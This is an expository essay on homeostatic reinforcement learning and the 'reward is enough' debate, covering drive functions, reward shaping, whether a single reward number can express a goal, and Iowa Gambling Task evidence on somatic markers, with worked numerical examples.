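Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, noticed that in the original model, the internal state doesn't change if the agent does nothing. An agent that had reached its set point could stop acting and remain satisfied forever. In their version, time is continuous and the agent's internal state drifts, so it has to keep acting to stay at its set point. Resources run down, and fatigue builds up until the agent can no longer run, and then can no longer walk.

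Reward becomes the rate at which the drive is falling, and the identity becomes

V = D₀ + ln(γ) · J

Here V is the return and J is the discounted total of all future drive. Since γ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a higher return again means less deviation. When γ is 0.9, ln(γ) is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 of the step-by-step version. Another advantage is that discounting now depends on how long the agent waits. In the original model it depended only on how many actions came first, so a minute's delay could count as much as an hour's.

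The designers give the agent its drive function, but not a description of its body. It uses one neural network to learn how its internal state and its surroundings respond to its actions, and a second to estimate J. In a follow-up paper, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues put such an agent in a square area with two resources. At first its reserves fell below zero, which no animal would survive. By 14,000 steps it was going straight to whichever resource it lacked and keeping both reserves near their set points. The researchers didn't run an agent without internal variables for comparison, so the simulation shows only that an agent can learn to regulate itself in this way.

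### What counts as internal

If the agent doesn't have to be alive, it is less obvious which quantities belong to its inside. Sutton and Barto put the whole body in the environment. Lee and colleagues divide that environment in two, an internal part and an external part, and they do so by function, so an internal variable doesn't have to be physically inside anything. They give three criteria:

- The variable changes according to rules of its own. The weather affects body temperature, but only through a boundary such as the skin, and body temperature doesn't simply follow the weather.
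- It is relatively stable compared with the world outside, because the agent regulates it. A person stays at about 36.5°C through summer and winter.
- It is the source of the agent's primary reward. In an animal, if such a variable leaves its "viability zone", the animal dies.

The can-collecting robot's battery meets the first criterion and may meet the second, but it does not meet the third, because the robot is rewarded for collecting cans.

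Candia-Rivera (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Interoceptive machine framework*. A temperature reading is telemetry if a robot only reports it to its operator, but it becomes interoception when it affects what the robot does and helps keep the robot working. His candidate variables include energy, heat, strain on the motors and an agent's uncertainty about its own predictions, which even a program without its own hardware could track.

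Lee and colleagues expect internal variables to help with two old problems in machine learning. The first is deciding when to explore. An agent that only repeats what has worked may miss something better, but if it keeps trying new things, it never benefits from what it knows. Many designers add a bonus for novelty, but in a world that keeps changing, this may keep the agent exploring forever. Animals seem to explore according to their needs. Fruit flies short of nutrients tend to stay with patches of food, while well-fed flies range more widely. Hunger also makes flies more sensitive to food odours and less put off by unpleasant ones. An artificial agent could likewise explore when its reserves are high and fall back on what it knows when they are low.

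Low reserves probably should not always make an agent more conservative, as the animal at dusk shows. Candia-Rivera's formula allows for both responses. It includes a "temperature" that depends on the agent's internal state and sets how random its choices are. A designer can make the temperature fall as the agent's condition gets worse, so that the agent sticks to the best option it knows, or rise, so that it searches more widely. To choose between them, the designer needs to know whether the safe option is enough to sustain the agent.

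The other problem is that a neural network often forgets what it knew when it learns something new. Lee and colleagues suggest using the internal state to select which part of the network is active. A robot moved from an office to a warehouse would find different corridors and charging points, but a low battery would mean the same thing in both places. The battery level could therefore serve as a fixed reference while the rest of the robot's knowledge changed. Other researchers have reduced forgetting by switching between parts of a network according to context, but using internal variables as the context is still a proposal, as is using them to control exploration in deep neural networks.

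### Who chooses the set points

Homeostatic reward seems to move the designer's choice from the reward to the formula that produces it. Yoshida and colleagues present it as an improvement on ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer decides in advance what the agent should find rewarding, but someone still has to choose the set points, the exponents and the weight of each variable. In the 2024 simulation, the researchers chose 1 and 2 as the two set points. In an earlier model by Konidaris and Barto, the reward formula included explicit priorities for the different drives.

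In Candia-Rivera's version, the designer has to choose a preferred range for each variable instead of a set point, a weight for each variable, and a further weight, λ, for how much the internal state matters compared with the task. The total penalty for leaving the ranges is subtracted from the task reward. With simple subtraction, a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty, although he suggests that this design may keep success at the task from making up for serious internal damage. For example, a robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 60 for burning out a motor will burn out the motor to make the delivery.

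Defenders can reply that these values aren't arbitrary in animals, because survival limits them. A mammal that kept its body temperature at 45°C would die. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and exponents as quantities that evolution has tuned. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument by Hulme and colleagues that the drive function's properties are compatible with curves showing how an animal's chance of survival depends on its state.

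A robot also has physical limits that don't depend on its designer's preferences, such as the charge at which its battery dies and the heat at which its motors fail. One could measure how often robots of its type break down in each state and use that probability as the drive. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a robot fails to get back to base half the time when its charge is 5 per cent, one time in ten at 20 per cent and one time in a thousand at 80 per cent. Charging from 5 to 20 per cent would then give a reward of 0.4, and charging from 20 to 80 per cent only about 0.1. An overheated motor with a 30 per cent chance of burning out could be put on the same scale, so nobody would have to decide how to weigh heat against charge. Such a drive would also lead to the right choice in the dusk example, because the gamble halves the chance of death, while the sure meal leaves it at 1.

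The reply is only a partial answer, because survival doesn't settle everything even in animals. As Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge, evolution favours survival largely because it serves reproduction, and some parents sacrifice themselves for their young. In a robot, the chance of breaking down can replace the weights among the internal variables, but it doesn't determine λ. Somebody still has to decide how many deliveries a motor is worth, and the answer will be different for a cheap drone and a Mars rover. A program that runs on rented servers and can be restarted at will has no obvious natural limit, so its designer would decide what counts as its "energy level".

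The objection may also matter less than it seems to for whether an agent chooses well. No animal chose its own set points, and a person who drinks when thirsty isn't choosing badly just because evolution set how much water the body needs. The designer's role does affect how far one can trust the result. An agent that regulates itself well will also protect itself well if its set points and weights match the real dangers. Otherwise it can keep its drive low and still come to harm, like the animal that takes the sure meal at dusk.

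## The view that reward and learned value are enough

A robot that earns a point for every can it collects has a reason to look after its battery, because it collects nothing once the battery is dead. Some reinforcement-learning researchers think good choices in general arise the same way. If choosing well earns more reward, an agent that becomes good at earning reward will choose well, even without a living body or a homeostatic drive.

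### Abilities that come from reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Its example is a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. The reward depends only on hunger, but a squirrel without these abilities would often go hungry.

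This argument doesn't depend on hunger. Silver and colleagues think the squirrel would need much the same abilities if its reward were survival time, reproductive success or the absence of pain. They also imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company. Like Sutton and Barto, they count the agent's body, if it has one, as part of the environment.

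The main evidence for this view is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned to play safe when it was ahead, which is a sensible way to handle risk, although nobody had rewarded it for caution itself. AlphaZero had no body and no internal variables to regulate. But the rules of Go never change, and a program can play as many games as its training requires. Silver and Sutton (2025) admit in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents of this kind did not move from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world.

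The argument also bears on the hours EVR spent choosing a restaurant. Silver and colleagues assume that the world carries on while the agent thinks, so an agent that is still deciding whether to run from a lion may get eaten. An agent that loses reward by deliberating too long has a reason to learn when to stop. Some knowledge has to be there from the start, since a newborn gazelle can't learn about lions by trial and error, and Silver and colleagues accept that evolution or a designer may have to supply it. They also mention that emotions might serve reward, but don't explain how. Their hypothesis is therefore compatible with inborn feelings but doesn't require them.

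The hypothesis is also a more modest claim than it sounds. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds at maximising reward, so almost by definition it has whatever abilities success requires. They further conjecture that a powerful agent in a rich environment will in practice learn these abilities from experience. This conjecture could more easily be wrong, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent will need.

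In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton prefer to base an AI system's reward on what happens after someone acts on its answer. Developers often reward language models instead according to what a person thinks of an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes hunger and "pleasure/pain" alongside costs, error rates, profits and exam results. A health assistant, for example, could earn reward based on its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, or on how much the user says a headache hurts.

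These bodily signals come from the user, so the assistant could learn to give good advice about headaches without ever having one. Man and Damasio complained that researchers define intelligence as achieving goals without saying whose goals. Silver and Sutton answer that the goals can be the user's. A neural network would combine the relevant signals into one number according to what the user asked for, and would adjust over time based on the user's satisfaction.

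### Homeostatic reward as ordinary reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning looks like a rival to this view, but some algebra turns a homeostatic agent into an ordinary one.

The algebra relies on reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. This can go wrong. A robot that gets a bonus for every step towards a can may learn to step back and forth for the bonuses. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with a method that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds to each reward the term

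γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Over an endless run, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so these terms cancel, provided the potentials stay within some limit. Only −Φ(start) remains, and the agent can't change where it started. The extra term therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Now let the potential be −D, so that a state is better the smaller the drive. The shaping term becomes D(now) − γD(next), and the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

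D(now) − D(next) = [D(now) − γD(next)] − (1 − γ)D(next)

The part in square brackets is the shaping term, which does not change the best policy. The remaining term is a penalty at each step of (1 − γ) times the next drive, which also appears in Keramati and Gutkin's identity for the return. A homeostatic agent therefore has the same best policy as an ordinary reward maximiser that receives only this penalty and whose state includes its energy, water and temperature.

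The hungry agent from the earlier examples shows what the shaping term does. At an energy of 4, its drive is 36, and a meal of +2 lowers it to 16. Under homeostatic reward, eating gives 20 and not eating gives 0. With the running penalty alone and γ = 0.9, the agent loses 1.6 if it eats and 3.6 if it doesn't, a difference of only 2. That difference recurs at every later step that the agent stays at 6 instead of 4, and the discounted total is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Both agents should value the meal equally, although the homeostatic agent gets the benefit at once and the other gets it over many steps.

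A drive used in this way is a bit like a ready-made value function. It gives the agent a rough estimate of how good each internal state is before the agent has learned this itself. That can speed up learning without changing what there is to learn.

The equivalence can fail if the agent can die. Suppose the agent is stuck at an energy of 4 with no food. With homeostatic reward, it earns 0 whether it lives or dies. If it receives only the running penalty, the total is 36 if it lives forever but only 3.6 if it dies after the first step, so it does better to die. Death ends the series, so the potentials no longer cancel. To keep the two agents equivalent, the designer has to continue the penalty after death.

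With that repair, if a homeostatic reward makes a policy best, some ordinary reward would too. Drives can still be useful, because a designer has to choose some reward and a drive may be a good choice. A homeostatic agent's advantage, if it has one, could come from a better choice of reward, faster learning, or what the agent can observe, but not from a special kind of goal.

### What a battery gauge is worth

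An example with invented figures shows the effect of observation alone. A robot's charge is equally likely to be low or high. Working earns 10 if the charge is high, but if it is low, the robot breaks down and earns −100. Recharging earns 0.

| | Charge high | Charge low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Always recharge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the gauge, then choose | 10 | 0 | 5 |

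A robot that can't observe its charge does best by never working, which earns 0. A robot with a gauge works when the charge is high, recharges when it is low, and earns 5 on average. Both robots have the same reward function, and neither has a set point or a drive. The whole gain comes from observing an internal variable, so it requires interoception but not homeostasis.

A robot with no battery gauge could use memory instead. If a full battery lasts for exactly one task, the robot only needs to remember its last action to alternate between recharging and working, which again earns 5 per step.

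Memory is less reliable when the battery is unreliable. If one recharge in twenty fails, a robot that relies on memory sometimes sets off with an empty battery. If it recharges once before each task, it earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 per task, or 2.25 per step. Always recharging twice raises this to about 3.2 per step, because two independent recharges both fail only once in 400 times, but the second recharge takes an extra step. A robot with a gauge recharges again only after a failure and earns about 4.9 per step. Sensing the body directly is therefore useful when it changes in unexpected ways, which fits the emphasis that supporters of internal variables put on monitoring.

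If researchers compare a homeostatic agent that can observe its energy level with an ordinary agent that can't, the homeostatic agent may do better because it has that extra information, rather than because of its homeostatic drive. A fair comparison has to give both agents the same observations.

### Feelings as a value function

The arguments so far don't explain Elliot's flat emotions. One way to explain them is to treat feelings as the human version of a value function. Sutskever is often associated with this idea because of his interview with Patel, but he spoke quite tentatively there.

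Patel first brought up value functions after Sutskever described the man who needed hours to choose his socks. He suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, since it would tell a person what the end reward of a decision should be. He then asked whether models didn't get this implicitly from pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Sutskever answered, "I think it could. I'm just saying it's not 100% obvious." When Patel asked what the machine-learning counterpart of emotion was, Sutskever said that it should be "some kind of a value function thing", though he didn't think there was a great analogy at the time.

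A little later he said, more carefully, that the case may suggest that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way, and that evolution hard-coded this. On that account, emotions influence a person's estimates of value but are not the same thing as those estimates, which can include a lot that the person has learned.

Our emotions mostly come from our mammal ancestors, and he also suggested that such a simple system works so well because simple things tend to be useful in a wider range of situations than complex ones. Emotions can still go wrong. His example was hunger, if it counts as an emotion, which guides people badly where food is abundant. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about a talk on reward, similarly treats pleasure and pain as signals of reward and value that sometimes diverge from the actual reward. For example, an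 athlete puts up with pain in training for the sake of a later goal.

The comparison with a value function helps explain Elliot's indecision. An agent that chooses by comparing the values of its options can't choose if they all have the same value, however well it can describe them. Damasio said that options become nearly equal for a person without somatic markers, which he thought of as bodily. But the same thing would happen to a chess program, which has no body, if it scored every position as 0, even though it could still list all the legal moves and work out where each one leads.

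The comparison fits some agents better than others. In many training methods, the value function only helps to improve the policy, so the designer can delete it after training and the agent will act exactly as before. If human feelings worked like that, brain damage in adulthood should have left Elliot's old habits of choice intact and only stopped him from learning new ones. But he had trouble with decisions he must have made hundreds of times, such as how to sort documents. So if feelings are a value function, people must use it at the moment of choice, as a chess program does when it compares positions.

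Sutskever also claimed that a value function only makes learning faster, but that claim was about training. An agent built to consult its values may still need them when it acts.

Whether pretraining can supply such values is an empirical question. Human writing is full of people's judgements about what went well and what they regret, and Sutskever described pretraining data as the world "as projected by people onto text". Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Silver and Sutton say this sidesteps the need for a value function, because human judgement replaces the values the machine would otherwise have to estimate. A language model's ability to tell good options from bad may therefore come partly from people, who have bodies. But Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on people's judgements can't discover good strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

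### Whether one number can express a goal

Everything so far assumes that reward can express what the agent ought to do. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. "Reward is enough" is a separate claim about the abilities that come from pursuing a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) worked out exactly what Sutton's hypothesis requires.

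They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They then ask when a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, can express those preferences. They prove that it can if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
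- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to the same flip for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if it prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
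- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two histories can weaken the preference between them, by a factor γ, but can't reverse it.

Hunger can be an ordinary reward, provided that the reward can depend on an internal variable such as the animal's energy. Hunger seems to break the last condition because a hungry animal prefers a meal to a nap, but prefers the nap if a large meal comes before both options. Including energy in the animal's observations removes the problem, because eating at an energy of 4 and eating at an energy of 10 are then different experiences and can have different rewards.

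Adding information to the state also makes some other goals expressible as rewards. Abel and colleagues consider an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. If its state is only its position, no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than every other policy, because an agent that mixed them would earn just as much. A Markov reward can express the goal if the state also includes the agent's last direction. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial worlds, and nearly always found some sets that no Markov reward could express.

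A case from Bowling and colleagues is closer to choice under risk. An agent wants a high return but dislikes variation. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that its total is always 1. To do this it has to remember the first reward, and a reward based only on the latest step can't make it choose this way. An energy level is this kind of memory because it sums up what the animal has eaten and used so far, which the animal at dusk needs to know to decide whether to gamble.

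Extra memory doesn't help with every goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only best policy, because if all three moves are equally good, always playing rock is just as good as mixing them. Mixing would be better against an opponent who learns the agent's habits, but the reason to mix would then come from the opponent.

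Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, are more worried about completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Some people hold that happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, have no common measure, but a reward function has to put them on the same scale. The objection is serious as an account of what people value, but an agent that has to act will still do one thing or the other. EVR may even show what happens when completeness fails. He drove to two restaurants and still had no preference to act on, whereas someone who was indifferent between them could have tossed a coin.

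### Needs that cannot replace each other

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number can't guide an intelligent agent, and that it should receive several separate rewards. They argue from cases like hunger, where no amount of water makes up for a lack of food. Evolution may have selected for reproduction alone, but it produced animals with many goals, which have to deal with hunger, thirst, pain and the company of others. Even salt intake involves separate signals from taste, digestion and the blood.

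Silver and colleagues had said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose that an animal needs 10 units each of energy and water and has three plans for the day:

| Plan | Energy | Water | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only eat | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Only drink | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 | 51 |

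If the two needs have equal weight, the extreme plans score 5 and the compromise scores 4. If one need weighs more, the plan that serves it scores more than 5, and the compromise still scores 4. No weighting selects the compromise, although it may be the only plan that keeps the animal alive.

The last column, however, comes from Keramati and Gutkin's formula with the exponents used earlier (n = 4, m = 2). This formula also gives a single number, but it ranks the compromise far ahead because it penalises one large deficit more than two moderate ones. The example is therefore a good argument for the shape of the homeostatic drive and an objection to adding needs up in proportion, but not to combining them into a single number.

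Strict priorities are harder to handle. Suppose a designer insists that no number of deliveries is worth any extra risk to a robot's motor. This preference violates continuity, and in general no finite weight on the motor can express it. But a robot that followed this rule would never leave its dock, since every trip carries some risk. Animals don't follow such a rule, because they leave shelter to look for food.

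Limits on risk are a more realistic case. Suppose the designer wants as many deliveries as possible with at most a 1 per cent chance of losing the robot. A quiet plan with no risk is then better than a busy plan with a 2 per cent risk, which is over the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot follows its plan or stays in its dock, the busy plan's overall risk falls to 1 per cent, which is allowed, and the busy plan becomes the better one. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more formal example of the same kind. They conclude that such problems don't always count as goals in their sense, but many designers want to set limits like this and may have to impose them separately from the reward.

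Vamplew and colleagues also say that one signal can't represent both pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. That seems too strong, because a reward can penalise injury heavily and mild hunger lightly, and an agent that learns the consequences will deal with the injury first.

Their better argument is that an agent can adjust almost immediately when the importance of food, water or safety changes if it has learned separately how its actions affect each one, whereas an agent that has only ever seen the total has to relearn what to do. Silver and Sutton accept that one fixed signal doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose agent, so they let the user's goal determine how the signals combine. Silver and colleagues also allow an agent to learn from observations other than reward. An agent could therefore track its needs separately and still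 maximise a single number.

### What the best policy is and what training finds

The most serious difficulty for this view is that an agent may never learn the good policy its reward defines. The shaping result concerns only the best policy. Abel and colleagues distinguish reward's role in defining the task from its role in leaving "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it, and their proofs cover only the first.

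The robot with the battery gauge could easily get stuck. If it starts by choosing at random and hasn't yet connected the gauge with the outcome, it loses 45 points on average each time it works. It may learn that working is bad and stop, earning 0 from then on, even though the reward is correct and the gauge shows the information it needs. A reward for raising its charge might help it learn to use the gauge sooner, but it might also teach the robot to sit in its dock with a full battery.

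Learning can also be so slow that, in practice, an agent never learns at all. If a task has twenty steps with two options each, and rewards only a fully correct sequence, an agent that guesses will need about a million attempts on average to succeed once. If it gets a signal after each choice, it needs at most two tries per step, or forty in all. Sutskever's claim that a value function only saves time may be correct in principle, but an animal's lifetime and a developer's budget are limited. Evolution may have hard-coded feelings for this reason, even if a learner with enough time could do without them.

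Supporters of reward can answer that an agent doesn't have to start from nothing. Silver and colleagues point out that a learned value function turns a rare reward into frequent signals, because the agent learns to recognise situations that tend to precede the reward. An agent can also learn to predict the effects of its actions and plan ahead, or watch what others do. A language model starts with much knowledge from human writing, so it seldom has to guess at random. None of these methods needs a drive, but only experiments can show how well they work.

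Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental weakness of current models is that they generalise much worse than people do. He gave the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours without an external teacher, thanks to an immediate sense of how badly it is going. He described this sense as a human value function and called it very robust, apart from exceptions such as addiction. Evolution might explain part of people's advantage, since our ancestors needed to see and move well. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and no ancestor needed those, so Sutskever suspects that people have a better way of learning. If he is right, giving a machine hunger, a battery to protect or a better reward would not by itself make it learn as people do.

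## Whether bodily signals cause good choices in people

According to Damasio's explanation of Elliot, healthy people choose well partly because bodily signals steer them away from bad options, and patients with vmPFC damage choose badly because they don't get these signals. If this is wrong, these patients give little reason to think that a machine needs a body, or a substitute for one, to choose well. The main test of the explanation has been the Iowa Gambling Task, which Damasio's group at the University of Iowa developed because patients like Elliot did well on existing laboratory tests.

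### The four decks

A player sits in front of four decks of cards that look the same, with a loan of $2,000 in play money. The experimenter asks the player to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time from any deck. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a penalty:

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
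|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in ten cards | five, totalling $1,250 | one of $1,250 | five, totalling $250 | one of $250 |
| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Players can't calculate exactly what each deck gains or loses as they play. When the researchers asked healthy people with superior memory and intelligence to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, none could do this calculation. They had to rely on a rough sense of which decks were risky, as people often do in life.

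Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, gave the game to 44 healthy people, to EVR and to six similar patients. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then gradually moved to C and D. EVR and the other patients started in the same way but kept going back to A and B, the bad decks, and took more cards from them than from C and D. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, although several had poor memories. EVR played three more times over the following months and did no better, while five healthy people who repeated the game improved.

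The game could evidently detect patients with both vmPFC damage and a record of bad decisions, which no laboratory test had done before. But because the researchers had picked patients who had both, the study can't show how often the damage leads to bad choices. The game also measures a different failing from the one in the restaurant story, since EVR chose from the decks without getting stuck but made mostly bad choices.

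### A learner with no body

A very simple program can learn to avoid the bad decks. It keeps an estimate of what a card from each deck is worth, starting at 0, and after each card it moves that deck's estimate a tenth of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

In deck B, the first penalty comes after nine wins. The first win raises the estimate to 10, the second raises it to 19, and by the ninth it is about 61. The next card pays 100 and costs 1,250, a net loss of 1,150, which lowers the estimate to about −60. If deck D's penalty also comes on the tenth card, its estimate climbs to about 31 and then drops to about 8. A program that usually picks the deck with the highest estimate will therefore stop choosing B after one penalty but continue choosing D.

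These estimates are a simple value function, and the program has no body, so a person's success at the game doesn't by itself show that bodily signals influenced their choices.

The same program can also play badly. The fraction by which it moves its estimate is called the learning rate, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 has this effect on the estimate for deck B:

| | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.5 |
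|---|---|---|
| After nine wins | 61 | 100 |
| After the first penalty | −60 | −525 |
| After four more wins | −5 | 61 |
| After nine more wins | 38 | 99 |

The penalty lowers the fast learner's estimate of deck B far more, but that estimate also recovers sooner. If the fast learner occasionally tries deck B again, four wins raise its estimate above 50, the most that a good deck ever pays. The slow learner's estimate is still below 50 when the next penalty is due. A player with a body and a sense of value can therefore still do badly at this game by giving recent cards too much weight.

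### Sweating before a bad card

To find out whether people use bodily signals when they choose, the Iowa group measured skin conductance as well as choices. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so conductance rises when a person is aroused, even if the person doesn't notice. In 1996 the group reported a link between skin conductance responses before a choice and success at the game. According to the review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, the case for somatic markers depends largely on this link.

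A year later, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, added pauses after the first 20 cards and then after every 10, when they asked players for everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain which ones were bad, and why, by about card 80, though some players never could.

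All the players, including the patients, had skin responses after they turned over a card. The healthy players also began to respond in the five seconds before they chose, more strongly when they were about to take a card from a bad deck. According to the researchers, these early responses and the shift to the good decks both began before the players had even a hunch about which decks were bad. The patients never developed the early response, and several kept choosing from the bad decks after working out which ones they were. Some healthy players never worked this out but had the early response and chose well.

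So knowing about the decks seemed to be neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing well, while the early bodily response was associated with good choices in both groups. The patients' bodies responded to wins and losses, but not to a card they had not yet turned over, as Damasio's account predicts. But a signal associated with good choices may not cause them, and the claim that it comes before knowledge of the decks turned out to be weak.

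### What the players knew

Open questions can miss a lot because people may not mention ideas they are unsure about. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore had 40 Carnegie Mellon University students play the game and asked only half of them the original questions. The other half rated each deck, named the one they would choose if they could use only one from then on, and estimated how much each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were.

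These estimates imply how much a player should expect to gain or lose per card. A player who said that deck B pays $100 per card, with a $1,250 penalty on one card in ten, should expect to lose an average of $25 per card (100 − 1,250/10 = −25).

With the original questions, the students seemed to choose well while they had only a hunch, as the Iowa players had. But the detailed questions showed that after the first 20 cards, most students already knew which decks had served them best so far, and this remained true every time the researchers asked. Students who chose well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. Apart from a few early cards, when students were probably still trying things out, only two chose well without such figures. One seems to have given up and chosen at random after losing $1,250 on deck B for the second time. The other gave inconsistent figures but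 could explain in words what was wrong with the bad decks.

The detailed questions might have taught the students to think harder about the decks. If so, it made little difference to how they played, since they took about 64 of their 100 cards from decks C and D, compared with about 59 in the other group. Choosing at random would give 50, so neither group did very well. Healthy people often pick bad cards too, so a low score alone isn't a sign of brain damage.

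Maia and McClelland concluded that unconscious bodily signals aren't necessary to explain how healthy people play. They added that being able to report something when asked doesn't prove that a person used it to choose. The students' answers and choices could both have come from the same memories, without conscious reasoning.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that this objection didn't bear on their hypothesis, which requires an emotional signal, conscious or unconscious, regardless of how much the player knows about the decks. They also argued from the new results that knowledge doesn't guarantee good choices even in healthy people, since the students had known the best decks more reliably than they had chosen them.

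Maia and McClelland (2005) gave a simpler explanation, that anyone unsure what the decks are worth should sometimes try one that looks worse to learn more. This seems plausible because the students didn't know when the game would end, so they always had some reason to try other decks. When asked which deck they would keep if they could use only one, which removes that reason, most named a good one.

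The two groups also disagreed about timing. Bechara and colleagues argued that the skin responses began too early to result from knowledge. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counted as a good deck. Because deck B starts with nine wins, the $100 decks are the best ones early in the game, and a student who said so after 20 cards was right about the cards seen so far. Maia and McClelland therefore checked their data for when students knew that the $50 decks were better. By card 50, at least 80 per cent of them did on every measure. They added that skin responses in the Iowa study did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between good and bad decks before about card 50.

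Maia and McClelland's result weakens the claim that bodily signals come before conscious knowledge, but it doesn't show that conscious knowledge comes first. They didn't measure skin conductance, and the Iowa group didn't ask detailed questions. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to do both with the same players.

### Bad decks and uncertain decks

Even if the skin response did come first, it might be a reaction to not knowing what the next card will bring, rather than a warning that the deck is bad. The bad decks are also the less predictable ones. A card from deck B usually brings 100 and occasionally −1,150, a standard deviation of 375. A card from deck D usually brings 50 and occasionally −200, a standard deviation of 75. The results of deck A are likewise about five times as spread out as those of deck C.

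Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues (2002) that used a version of the game in which the good decks were the unpredictable ones. Players had stronger skin responses before taking cards from the good decks, but still clearly preferred those decks. If the response were a warning, they should have avoided them.

Bechara and the Damasios suggested in reply that the response may have been a negative marker in the original game and a positive one in the new version. That is possible, since Damasio had always allowed for positive markers. But skin conductance measures only how strong a response is. If the same rise can discourage a choice in one game and encourage it in another, the brain needs a further signal to tell the two apart, and that signal would matter more to the choice than the rise itself. According to Maia and McClelland, the Iowa group had not produced evidence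 of any bodily measure that distinguishes good from bad.

### Getting over a first impression

In 1994, Bechara and colleagues considered three explanations for the patients' choices: too much attraction to rewards, too little concern about punishment, or indifference to the future in general. To decide between them, the researchers reversed the order of the game's outcomes so that punishment came immediately and reward came later. The patients gave more weight to the immediate punishment than to the later reward, which counted against the first two explanations. The researchers concluded that these patients were short-sighted about future outcomes, good or bad.

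Maia and McClelland found a flaw in this. In the original game, the penalty comes with the card that carries it, so the "future" consequence of choosing a bad deck is occasional rather than delayed. A player who cared only about the next card should still choose C or D, because the next card is worth $25 on average from those decks and −$25 from the others. Patients who gave too much weight to what happens on every card, and too little to what happens on only some cards, would behave as these patients did in both versions of the game.

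Their own explanation starts from the order of the cards. Deck B looks excellent for nine cards, so players come to prefer it and then have to give up that preference. People with vmPFC damage may be bad at this. In an earlier study by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes earned points by touching one pattern on a screen and leaving another alone. When the rule was reversed, they could say that it had changed but didn't adapt. Fellows and Farah later found that patients whose damage was confined to the vmPFC learned the first rule normally but had the same difficulty when it was reversed. In both studies, the patients who had more trouble with reversals also had more trouble in daily life.

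If this is the explanation, changing the order of the cards should help the patients. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) shuffled the cards within each deck so that the $100 decks no longer looked better at the start, and changed nothing else. Maia and McClelland report that the patients' overall performance was then indistinguishable from that of healthy people.

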